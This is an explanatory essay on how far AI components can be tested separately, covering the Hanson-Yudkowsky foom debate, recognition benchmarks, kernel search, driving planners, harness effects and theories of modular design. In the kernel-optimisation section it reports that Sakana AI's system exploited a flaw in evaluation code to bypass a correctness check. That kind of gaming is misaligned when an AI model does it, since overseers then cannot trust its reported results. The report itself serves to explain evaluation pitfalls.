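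Blind people's brains adapt in a similar way. A 2000 report describes a woman, blind from early life, who lost her ability to read Braille after strokes damaged the visual cortex on both sides of her brain, although her sense of touch was otherwise normal. Her visual cortex had evidently become necessary for reading with her fingers.

The face area seems able to work without sight. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023), six people blind from early life and ten sighted people listened to simple drawings that software had converted into sound. Faces in this form activated the left face area of the blind participants. This suggests that something directs faces to that part of the brain even in people who have never seen one. The study included only six blind people, so the result needs repeating.

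Researchers also disagree about whether the area is specifically for faces. Some studies found that it responds to cars and birds. One explanation is that it handles any category a person is expert in, and everyone is expert in faces. Kanwisher and Yovel reject this, partly because CK lost his expertise with toy soldiers but could still recognize faces. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* (2023), whose title refers to artificial creatures that psychologists train people to tell apart, describes the dispute as unresolved.

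Training alone can produce a division between face and object processing in artificial networks. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise objects did poorly on faces, and networks trained on faces did poorly on objects. Networks trained on both tasks developed a separate system for each, though nothing in their design required it. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages use general visual processing, and only the final stages deal specifically with faces.

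### Specialised parts that can't be tested apart

A mind can have specialised parts that are still hard to study by testing them separately. The network that Dobs and colleagues describe has such parts, and damage to its final face stages should impair face recognition far more than object recognition. But those stages have learned to use the particular numbers that the early stages produce. If a researcher retrained the early stages from a new random start, the numbers would represent different things and the unchanged face stages would probably fail, so she couldn't judge either half properly without the other.

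She can get around this by drawing the boundary elsewhere. The early stages and the face stages together take in a picture and put out a name, so she can score them without running anything else. She could also train a network on faces only, which is roughly how face-recognition software works. Such a component is easy to test because its input and correct output are clear. Central reasoning, in Fodor's account, has no such boundary, since its input could be anything the person knows.

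Dividing a network into parts from the start doesn't guarantee that the parts will have separate functions either. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied small artificial networks already divided into parts. The parts specialised only when the environment had meaningfully separable features, and did so more readily when the network was short of resources. Their degree of specialisation also changed over time, so tests at different moments could give different results. Much larger networks may behave differently.

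One part of the mind can also depend on another to learn. A child may learn to recognise her aunt's voice by hearing it while looking at her aunt's face. Years later she can recognise the voice on the telephone. An experimenter could then test her voice recognition on its own, but training it without face recognition would have been much harder.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The same disagreement about parts entered AI forecasting through a debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued on their shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and the institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself at explosive speed. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless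 to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

Hanson saw the mind as a large collection of useful modules. He later wrote that a system able to do a wide range of tasks well would probably need thousands of modules, and that making it much better would mean greatly improving thousands of them. He expected progress to be gradual and to come from many groups, because one small project couldn't supply all those improvements. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in 1968. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He foresaw much of modern computing, but his team never became radically productive and broke up in the 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

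Yudkowsky expected a few insights into the general design of minds to matter far more. He pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same layout as human ones. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans can do enormously more than chimpanzees. He thought a few late changes to an AI's design might have a similarly large effect, but admitted that this evidence was only suggestive.

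In Hanson's picture, thousands of modules improve separately, so thousands of teams can test them without waiting for the whole system. But he also thought that most mental tasks use many modules, and that software is fragile and depends on its context, so a module that does well alone may fail in combination. If a team tests it in the whole system instead, the improvement from any one module will be tiny and easy to miss.

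The cost of detecting a small gain rises steeply. Suppose two versions of a system each answer about half the questions on a benchmark correctly, and each gets its own random sample of questions. For a gain of *d* to be twice the typical sampling error, each version must answer about

*n* = 2 / *d*²

questions. A design insight that adds 10 percentage points (*d* = 0.1) shows up after about 200 questions. A better module that adds a tenth of a point (*d* = 0.001) needs about 2 million. Giving both versions the same questions reduces these numbers, but a gain a hundred times smaller still takes roughly ten thousand times as many questions.

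In Yudkowsky's picture, by contrast, progress comes from a few large insights, which need only a few tests and should have obvious effects, possibly even in a small system. But an insight into how the whole mind should be organised isn't part of any one component, so testing components separately can't detect its benefit. If that benefit appears only above a certain size, as the comparison with chimpanzees might suggest, a small-scale test of the whole system would miss it too.

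### What they have said about language models

Hanson and Yudkowsky have both since commented on large neural networks, and neither thinks they refute his position. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He was surprised that systems with such simple designs began to generalise, and that they improved so fast with more compute. He also conceded that he hadn't expected capabilities to grow so much without any self-improvement. This made it more plausible to him that AI might spend some time at an interesting level below superintelligence.

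In *Foom Update*, published in May 2022, Hanson agreed that the new systems were impressive and that they used relatively simple designs with enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets. But he saw little in them to support a sudden explosion, because they had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". He granted that design had made a substantial difference to performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He added that the best systems were not far ahead of the second and third best.

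Hanson wrote this before AI systems did much AI research, and his remark about self-improvement is now out of date. Each man was partly right about the sources of progress. In 2011 Hanson predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", which describes language models well. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as capable as a human one, and no evidence since then has supported this. But Hanson also thought well of Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, and language models overtook it without using its facts. One general design learned to translate, program and converse from the same training, without separate teams building a module for each skill.

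The many small improvements Hanson described still occurred. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor through many small changes. But OpenAI made those changes to the training and design of one shared network, where a change meant to improve one ability could affect all the others.

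## Which AI components can be tested alone, and which cannot?

Some abilities have never needed to share a network with others. Face recognition, one of Fodor's candidates for a module, and speech recognition have both been stand-alone software products for decades. Developers can improve either one without running a larger system, and buyers can compare rival products on a common scale.

### Matching faces

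A face-recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold above which the program treats two photographs as the same person. The program makes a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so a developer could make either error rate very low by letting the other rise.

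Developers send their programs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs them on its own photographs. NIST holds one error rate fixed and measures the other. ROC (2025), an American vendor, reports its false non-match rate on border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million.

One in a million is strict enough for checking a traveller against her own visa photograph. But if police used the same threshold to look for one face among 12 million people, they should expect a dozen false matches per search:

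12,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 12

Error rates for face recognition searches depend on the number of people enrolled as well as on the threshold, so NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines separate error rates for them.

In 2018 NIST found that the best face recognition programs failed in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. The Japanese company NEC reported an error rate of 0.07% in 2025 on a search of 12 million people. Another vendor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), came first on a search of that size in August 2026, and also cut its errors in searches with visa and border photographs by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. Measuring these gains did not require rebuilding a border gate or a police database.

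A program's rank depends on the kind of photograph. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in the March 2026 update of NIST's test, ROC's new program had the fourth-lowest error rate on police photographs but came 14th when one of the faces was turned at least 45 degrees. A buyer can therefore look at the ranking in the category closest to her own use.

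### Transcribing speech

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate. A tester lines up the program's transcript with a correct one and counts the words the program got wrong, left out or added:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose someone says the seven words "turn off the lights in the kitchen", and the program writes "turn of the lights in kitchen". One word is wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 2/7, or 29%. If it writes "turn on the lights in the kitchen", the rate is only 14%, but a voice assistant using this transcript would do the opposite of what the speaker wanted.

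Speech-recognition programs now make very few errors on clear English. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports that its program's error rate on a standard set of clean audiobook recordings is 0.16 percentage points lower than its strongest rival's, a relative reduction of 11.9%. This implies error rates of about 1.3% for the rival (0.16 / 0.119) and 1.2% for the new program. The same calculation gives 2.2% for a harder set of audiobook recordings. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026) reports that the best programs also reach low single-digit error rates on German medical interviews, where noise and specialist terms cause much of the difficulty.

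Speech recognition is far less accurate in languages with little training data. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) tested speech recognition programs on recordings about young people's health in three Ghanaian languages. Programs built for each language had error rates of 56% to 64%. Google's general-purpose Gemma 3n had an error rate of 141% in Dagbani, which can exceed 100% because words the program adds count as errors.

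A single word error rate is therefore a poor guide to which program to use. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which covered 86 models and 12 datasets by March 2026, also concludes that no model is best at everything and that neither one dataset nor one measure is enough. These are reasons to run more component tests, which are inexpensive, but researchers can still find out whether a recogniser has improved without building a whole assistant.

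### Faster versions of the same calculation

Component tests work best when a part has an exact specification. One example is a kernel, a small program that carries out one calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Testers only need to check that its output is correct, allowing for rounding, and measure its speed.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, exploits this. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores the results, keeping only the best correct programs for further changes. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) applies the same method to kernels for graphics chips. It holds the calculation fixed and returns detailed results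 after every attempt, including error logs and running times. Because no person has to check each attempt, such a system can test new programs as fast as its chips can run them.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was the way Google's kernels divided up large multiplications when training its Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported that the kernels became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The two figures are connected by a simple formula:

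cut in training time = share of training time the kernels take × cut in the kernels' own time

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so these kernels must have taken about 5% of the training time. Anyone who knew that share could have predicted the 1% saving without training a model, because the new kernels do the same calculation as the old ones and leave the model unchanged. On a training run that costs $430 million, 1% is about $4 million.

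The evaluator has to be sound, however. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote much faster kernels, then found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to bypass the correctness check. People who write kernels rarely look for such flaws, but an automated search that tries thousands of programs is likely to find any that exist.

### When a part's score can be trusted

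A little algebra explains why these components are easy to test. Suppose a part makes several kinds of error. Let *e₁*, *e₂* and so on be how often it makes each kind, and *c₁*, *c₂* and so on be how much harm one such error does to the larger system. Then

harm to the system = *c₁e₁* + *c₂e₂* + …

A component test also adds up errors, but with weights *w₁*, *w₂* and so on that the tester has chosen:

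component score = *w₁e₁* + *w₂e₂* + …

A part with a lower (better) score is certain to improve the system only if the score weights errors in proportion to the harm they cause, or if the part makes fewer errors of every kind. Word error rate weights all errors equally, which is why the transcript that turns the lights on scores better. The harm also depends on the rest of the system. A language model given "turn of the lights" will probably interpret it correctly, but a simple program that looks for the exact phrase "turn off" won't.

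The score therefore has to reflect how useful the part will be in whatever system it joins. A kernel's score does this almost automatically, since errors are ruled out and speed is useful everywhere. Face recognition has only two kinds of error, and a buyer who knows both rates can weight them for her own purposes. Speech recognition comes close, and testers can adjust for some of the differences between uses. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) ranks 37 models by weighting word errors and character errors equally, but visitors to its leaderboard can change the weights, because the best weighting depends on what the transcript is for.

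The calculation depends on two more conditions. The tester must know the right answers to count errors, as NIST does when it knows who is in each photograph. The part must also have a fixed interface, so that it receives the same kind of input and must produce the same kind of output in the test as in use. A face-recognition program meets this condition because its answer about one traveller doesn't affect the next image it receives.

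### Predicting a driver and driving a car

A self-driving car's planner plans the car's path for the next few seconds. Researchers can test it on recordings of human drivers by giving it the situation at each moment and measuring how far its planned path is from the driver's actual path. They call this an open-loop test because the planner's output doesn't affect its next input. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, and researchers measure progress, collisions and comfort.

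Dauner and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested a range of planners in both open and closed loop on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving with a simulator built on it. The planners ranked very differently on the two tests. A set of rules more than twenty years old, which keeps the car at a safe distance behind the one in front, scored 38 out of 100 in open loop. In closed loop it scored about 76 and beat every existing planner that had learned from data. The researchers' own open-loop model scored 86 in open loop but roughly 50 in closed loop.

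That model received only the centerline of its lane and the car's own recent motion, yet it predicted human driving better than its rivals did. A planner can evidently do very well on the open-loop test without any information about the traffic it might hit.

Open-loop scores also mislead because they don't reflect how errors accumulate. Suppose a planner makes a mistake in 0.1% of its decisions and makes 150 decisions in 15 seconds. In open loop it makes 0.15 mistakes on average, since the recording puts the car back on the human's path each time. In closed loop a mistake may take the car into a position that no human driver in the training data was in. If the planner then got every later decision wrong, the average would rise to about 11, more than 70 times the open-loop figure. This is the worst case, since real planners often recover.

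*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports the same contrast on nuPlan, with learned planners ahead in open-loop tests and rule-based planners ahead in closed-loop tests. It also warns that nuPlan's simulated traffic followed rules much like those of the winning planner, which may have given that planner an unfair advantage. Closed-loop simulation is a better test than a recording, but its results still depend on how accurately it models traffic.

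*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) still does not treat accurate prediction as a guarantee of reliable driving. It cites one study in which the car's own motion largely explained open-loop scores, and another in which planners with strong open-loop scores collided with other vehicles once those vehicles could react. It also lists a failure that open-loop tests can't detect, in which the car stops and makes no progress.

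### Dialogue systems, part by part

Before large language models, developers usually built a system for booking hotels or restaurants from four parts. One part worked out what the user's latest sentence meant. A tracker kept a running list of what the user wanted, a policy chose what to do next, and a generator put the chosen action into words. Each part had its own benchmark, and most papers reported improving one part as measured only on that part's benchmark.

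In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) combined published components into many complete systems and tested each one in conversation with a simulated user who had a goal, such as finding a cheap hotel. They then compared the results with the components' individual scores.

Components that did better at understanding sentences when tested alone generally made for better conversations, but this did not hold for tracking. A tracker called TRADE had done better than one called SUMBT on their shared benchmark, yet the system with TRADE met the user's goal in 22.4% of conversations, compared with 27.8% for the otherwise identical system with SUMBT. Takanobu and colleagues suspected errors in the benchmark's answer key. The benchmark also consists of finished conversations between people, whereas a tracker in use has to follow a conversation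 that its own mistakes may already have confused.

Testing the components that chose and worded replies raised a different problem. One model's replies were closer to human ones, but a rival trained by reinforcement learning was much better at finding places that met the user's requests. Researchers had scored wording by its overlap with human replies, which gives no extra weight to details such as a hotel's name. In complete systems, omitting or garbling such details seemed to matter more than unnatural phrasing.

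The 22.4% success rate also reflects how poorly these systems worked in 2020. When most conversations fail regardless of the tracker, small differences between trackers may not carry over to a system that works well. But the trackers' own benchmark could not have shown that most conversations were failing.

### "Changing anything changes everything"

D. Sculley and colleagues, who maintained machine-learning systems at Google, had warned about this in general terms in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They called it the CACE principle, short for "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a model uses a hundred pieces of information to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. If the form of one changes and engineers retrain the model, the weights it gives the other 99 may change too. The paper applies the same principle to training settings, the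 choice of data and nearly every other adjustment an engineer might make.

They also pointed out that improving one model can make a combination of models worse. This sounds paradoxical, but a small example shows how it happens. Three models answer yes-or-no questions, and the system goes with the majority. Each model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The system is right whenever at least two of them are:

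0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

An engineer now replaces the third model with one that is right 85% of the time. The new model gets everything right that the first model does, plus a quarter of the questions that the first model gets wrong. When the first model is right, which is 80% of the time, the new one agrees and the system is right. When the first model is wrong, the system needs both of the others to be right:

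0.8 + 0.2 × (0.25 × 0.8) = 84%

The new model was 5 percentage points better than the old one, but the system as a whole got almost 6 points worse. This happened because the new model makes mistakes similar to those of the other components, while the old model made different ones. Testing the new model alone could not have revealed this, no matter how good the test data was.

A similar problem arises when one team builds a small model to correct the mistakes of a bigger one. If another team later fixes the bigger model, the corrections no longer fit, and the two models together may perform worse. Sculley and colleagues warned that a long chain of such corrections can reach a deadlock, where improving any part makes the whole system worse.

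The principle is too strong if taken literally. Google could replace Gemini's kernels without changing anything else, because the new kernels gave the same results. The principle applies to parts that have learned from one another's output or that engineers have tuned to one another's faults, including most parts of a trained network. Finding out how strongly the ingredients of model training interact requires experiments on training itself.

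### The same model in two harnesses

Language models have replaced the four-part dialogue system, but a working agent still has at least two parts, the model and its harness. Developers usually publish benchmark scores as if the model alone produced them. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, show how misleading this can be.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, runs two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz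 (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail for the previous version. Users of the model can set how much it reasons before each answer, and ARC Prize tried every setting with both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
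| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort and the harness clearly interact. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45 percentage points with the standard harness but less than one with the adapted harness. A researcher who tested with only one harness would conclude that extra effort is either vital or a waste of money, depending on which harness they used. The difference is partly because a score of 98% has little room to rise. But the interaction still matters in practice, because the right effort setting for the model depends on the software around it.

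The harness can affect which model comes first. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, which put it almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which appear to use the adapted harnesses for these models, Astra leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%. Astra's lead is small, especially so close to the maximum, but Fable no longer has the lead of almost nine points that it had with the standard harness.

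Companies have argued over which comparison is fair. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics. The official harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on the settings that retain reasoning and condense old context. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that general settings open to all customers were acceptable but harnesses built around the benchmark were not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

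A harness built for the games can raise scores even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. On the benchmark's public games, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.33% with the official harness and 95.35% with theirs. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result, but this accounts for only a little of the 82-point gain.

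*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached the top ranks of the benchmark's public competition with an open model that had to run on a few chips without internet access. The system scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Its agents recorded confirmed and rejected rules in files. It also used a compressed version of the model, faster software for running it and further training on the agents' own attempts. Frieder concludes that the result came from many complementary choices rather than any single component. This does not show that the components work only together, since the same conclusion would follow if each added a small gain of its own.

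The cost of these tests matters as much to the pace of research as the interaction between model and harness. Once a model is trained, a developer can test a new harness on the whole system without paying for another training run. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so a developer could run at least 8,000 of them for the price of one training run like GPT-4.5's.

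### When voice assistants became one model

Developers of voice assistants gave up component tests that had worked. When OpenAI first let people talk to ChatGPT, in 2023, it used a chain of three models. A speech recogniser transcribed what the user said, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read it aloud. Only text passed between them, so each model had its own test: word error rate for the recogniser, ordinary text benchmarks for the language model, and listeners' ratings for the synthesiser.

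But the language model received and produced only text, so it couldn't tell whether the user was joking or crying, or whether two people were speaking, and it couldn't laugh or sing. The chain was also slow, with an average delay of 5.4 seconds when using GPT-4. The components' separate scores showed none of these problems. For example, a transcript of a sarcastic remark can have a word error rate of zero even though it omits the speaker's tone.

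In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a single network trained on text, images and sound together, which took in speech and produced speech directly. It replied in about a third of a second on average and could respond to tone of voice. It no longer needed to transcribe speech before replying, so testers lost the transcript they had used to check speech recognition separately.

Developers of single speech models had to build new tests for the complete system. OpenAI reused some of its text benchmarks by having a synthesiser read the questions aloud, though such recordings lack the accents, hesitations and background noise of real users. The testing company Artificial Analysis did something similar with 1,000 reasoning questions in December 2024. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly in writing but only 66% when it both heard the question and spoke the answer. When the speech recogniser and language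 model were separate components, an engineer could read the transcript to see which was at fault. With a single model, she has to design further experiments, such as spoken questions with written answers, to find out what caused the 26-point drop. OpenAI's later speech model, gpt-realtime, reached 82.8% on the same test in August 2025.

The single model also failed in ways that no part of the chain could have. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A synthesiser with only one voice can't do this, so nobody had needed a test for it. OpenAI added a separate program that checks the voice in the output and stops the conversation if it is not an approved one. Engineers can test that program alone because it has a fixed input and a known right answer.

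## How much does interdependence between parts slow improvement in theory?

Suppose a team is considering two changes to an AI system, A and B. The table gives the complete system's score with each combination, compared with the current version:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 0 | −1 |
| **With A** | −1 | +3 |

A team that tries one change at a time will test A, see the score fall and go back to the old version. It will then test B, reject it for the same reason and miss the gain of 3 from making both changes. The team ran the whole system both times, but that reveals an interaction only if the team tests the right combination of changes.

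After two changes have been tested separately, one extra run can test them together. But ten changes that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. If any one of those combinations could produce a large gain, nobody could do enough runs to find it.

### Watches that fall apart

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who worked with Newell, explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) how people and evolution might avoid such hopeless searches. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. When the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

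Let *p* be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds one part. To add *n* parts in a row without one, he needs on average

((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p* steps

If *p* is 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to assemble his 1,000 parts. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each unit of ten. He makes 111 units per watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,170 steps and works nearly 2,000 times faster. Simon estimated about 4,000 times faster because he approximated each of Hora's attempts as five steps, although a finished unit takes ten.

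Simon applied the same reasoning to problem solving, where a partial result that is recognisable as progress plays the same role as a stable unit. His example was a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can only try complete combinations should expect to need about 50 billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one by one in about 500 attempts.

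A click that tells the burglar when a dial is right is a perfect component test. He would also need about 500 attempts with a whole-system test that counted how many dials were right, because he could turn one dial until the count rose and then move on to the next. The search becomes practically impossible only when he gets no sign of progress until all ten dials are right. Having to run the whole system means each test takes more resources, while strong interaction between parts increases the number of tests.

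### Parts that are nearly separate

Most real systems fall between these extremes. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its subsystems are strong and the links between them are weak but not zero. He pictured a well-insulated building whose rooms have thick walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless of its neighbours, but the whole building takes days. Once the rooms have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough, because only a room's average temperature matters to the others.

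An engineer working on a nearly decomposable system could test most changes inside one subsystem, then check a few summary quantities against the rest of the system. Simon thought such systems were very rare among conceivable ones but common in nature, because complex things form much faster from stable intermediate pieces. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) similarly describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which complicated logic circuits evolved only after circuits of intermediate complexity had appeared.

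### How links between parts slow the search

Simon's watches show that stable units help, but they don't give a rate of improvement for a system whose parts remain linked. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derived one from a simple model of trial and error. It uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of parts in the technology.
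- *c* is its total cost, the sum of the costs of its parts.
- *d* is the number of parts whose costs change when designers change one part, including that part itself.
- *γ* (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part.
- *t* is the number of attempts so far.

At each attempt, designers pick a part at random. That part and the *d* − 1 others it affects get new random costs. The designers keep the change if the new costs add up to less than the old ones, and otherwise discard it.

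In the simplest case there is one part, and its new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (this makes *γ* = 1). If the current cost is *c*, the chance of beating it is also *c*, and a success halves the cost on average. The expected fall per attempt is therefore

*c* × *c*/2 = *c*²/2

A low cost is hard to improve both because successes are rare and because each one saves little.

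When a change affects *d* parts, all their new costs together have to beat the old total. Halving that total makes success 2 times rarer for one part, but 2*ᵈ* times rarer for *d* parts, since every one of them needs a low draw. The chance of success is thus proportional to *cᵈ*, or to *c*^(*γd*) for other values of *γ*. A success still saves an amount proportional to *c*, so on average

d*c*/d*t* = −*K c*^(*γd* + 1)

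where *K* is a constant and d*c*/d*t* is the change in cost per attempt. Dividing both sides by *c*^(*γd* + 1) and integrating gives

1/*c*^(*γd*) = *γdKt* + constant

After many attempts the constant hardly matters, and cost falls as a power of the number of attempts:

*c* ∝ *t*^(−1/(*γd*))

Halving the cost then takes 2^(*γd*) times as many attempts in total. With *γ* = 1:

| Other parts that each change affects | *d* | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Attempts needed to cut it to a tenth |
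|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 3 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 5 | 32 times as many | 100,000 times as many |

The exponent does not depend on the number of parts, *n*. A machine with a thousand parts, each affecting two others, eventually improves at the same rate as a similar machine with ten parts, though its slow start lasts longer. A mind made of Hanson's thousands of modules could therefore improve quickly if each module affected few others.

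In most real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. A part that affects many others can still get cheaper when designers change a connected part that affects fewer. Each part's rate of improvement therefore depends on the easiest way to make it cheaper, and the slowest-improving part limits the whole technology. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design with one such bottleneck. Its cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, whereas a design with four equally slow parts improved more steadily. The model is a mathematical version of Chollet's remark that the parts left behind become bottlenecks.

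In this model, interdependence slows improvement because good combinations are rarer, so designers need more attempts to find one. Testing doesn't add to the slowdown, because the total cost is the sum of the parts' costs and designers can judge a change by looking only at the parts it affects. If each attempt also required a run of the whole system, designers would need more tests and each would take more work, so the two effects would multiply.

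### Evidence from other technologies

Manufacturers often find that each doubling of total production cuts a product's cost by about 20%. McNerney and colleagues point out that their model gives this rate when *γd* is about 3. This match is weak support for the model, because nobody has a good way to measure *γ* independently and some value of *γ* would fit almost any rate.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the link between interaction and speed more directly. They took roughly the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies, whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They measured interactions by counting six words or word stems, including "prevent", "failure" and "overcome", that inventors often use when one part causes trouble for another. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster.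 The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the inverse count explains about 31% of the variation in the rate (0.56²).

The pattern held in 20 random selections of 14 technologies, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.81. But all these selections used the same words, so they can't show that the words measure interaction well. Inventors in a mature field that improves slowly may write more about its failures. Aircraft patents had the most of these words and CT scanner patents the fewest.

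Physics may explain part of the difference between fields. Basnet and Magee cite work by Daniel Whitney comparing computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. A chip designer can isolate components electrically because the components only pass information, at very low power. The designer of a powerful machine has to match its parts to one another to transfer energy efficiently, and then deal with side effects such as heat.

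### What a module is worth

If links between parts slow improvement, designers can try to remove them. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied the computer industry, explained the economics of doing so in *Design Rules* (2000). They treated each module as a financial option, because a company can try several new versions and use only the best. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* expresses the value of this choice through *Q*(*k*), the expected best result of *k* parallel attempts.

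Suppose a product has ten modules, a company makes four versions of each, and the quality of the versions is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. *Q*(4) is then 1.03, so the best of four versions is about one point above average.

If the company has to build four complete products and pick one, the standard deviation of a whole product's score is √10, or about 3.2 points, so the best of the four will be about 1.03 × 3.2 = 3.3 points above average. If it can pick the best version of each module separately, it gains 10 × 1.03 = 10.3 points from the same forty parts. It has in effect searched all 4¹⁰ possible products (more than a million) with forty component tests.

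That advantage depends on comparing versions of a module cheaply. If the modules don't interact but the company can compare them only inside a complete product, it needs 31 whole-system tests: one for a starting version and one for each of the three replacements for each of the ten modules. For a model the size of GPT-4.5, 31 runs would cost about $13 billion. If the modules do interact, even 31 tests may lead the company to the wrong combination.

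In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) say a module's value depends on the cost of independent experiments, how much the module's quality might vary, and its "visibility", which affects how much else designers must redo when they change it. They also subtract the cost of creating the modular design, so splitting a system into modules can be a bad investment.

Baldwin recalls that this work began as an attempt to explain why the computer maker Sun succeeded in the 1980s. Sun and its main rival, Apollo, both bought important components from other companies. But Sun's design was more modular, and Sun largely drove Apollo out of the market.

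Modularity can also reduce performance. According to *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), engineers are usually advised to prefer a modular product when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. OpenAI instead chose a less modular design when it replaced its chain of three speech models with a single model, GPT-4o.

### Twelve runs instead of 1,024

A team that can't split up its system can still choose its whole-system tests well. Statisticians have long known that changing several things at once, in a planned pattern, reveals more than changing them one at a time. In the example of A and B, a team that tests all four combinations will find that A lowers the score by 1 without B and raises it by 4 with B. A's average effect is +1.5, so it now looks promising.

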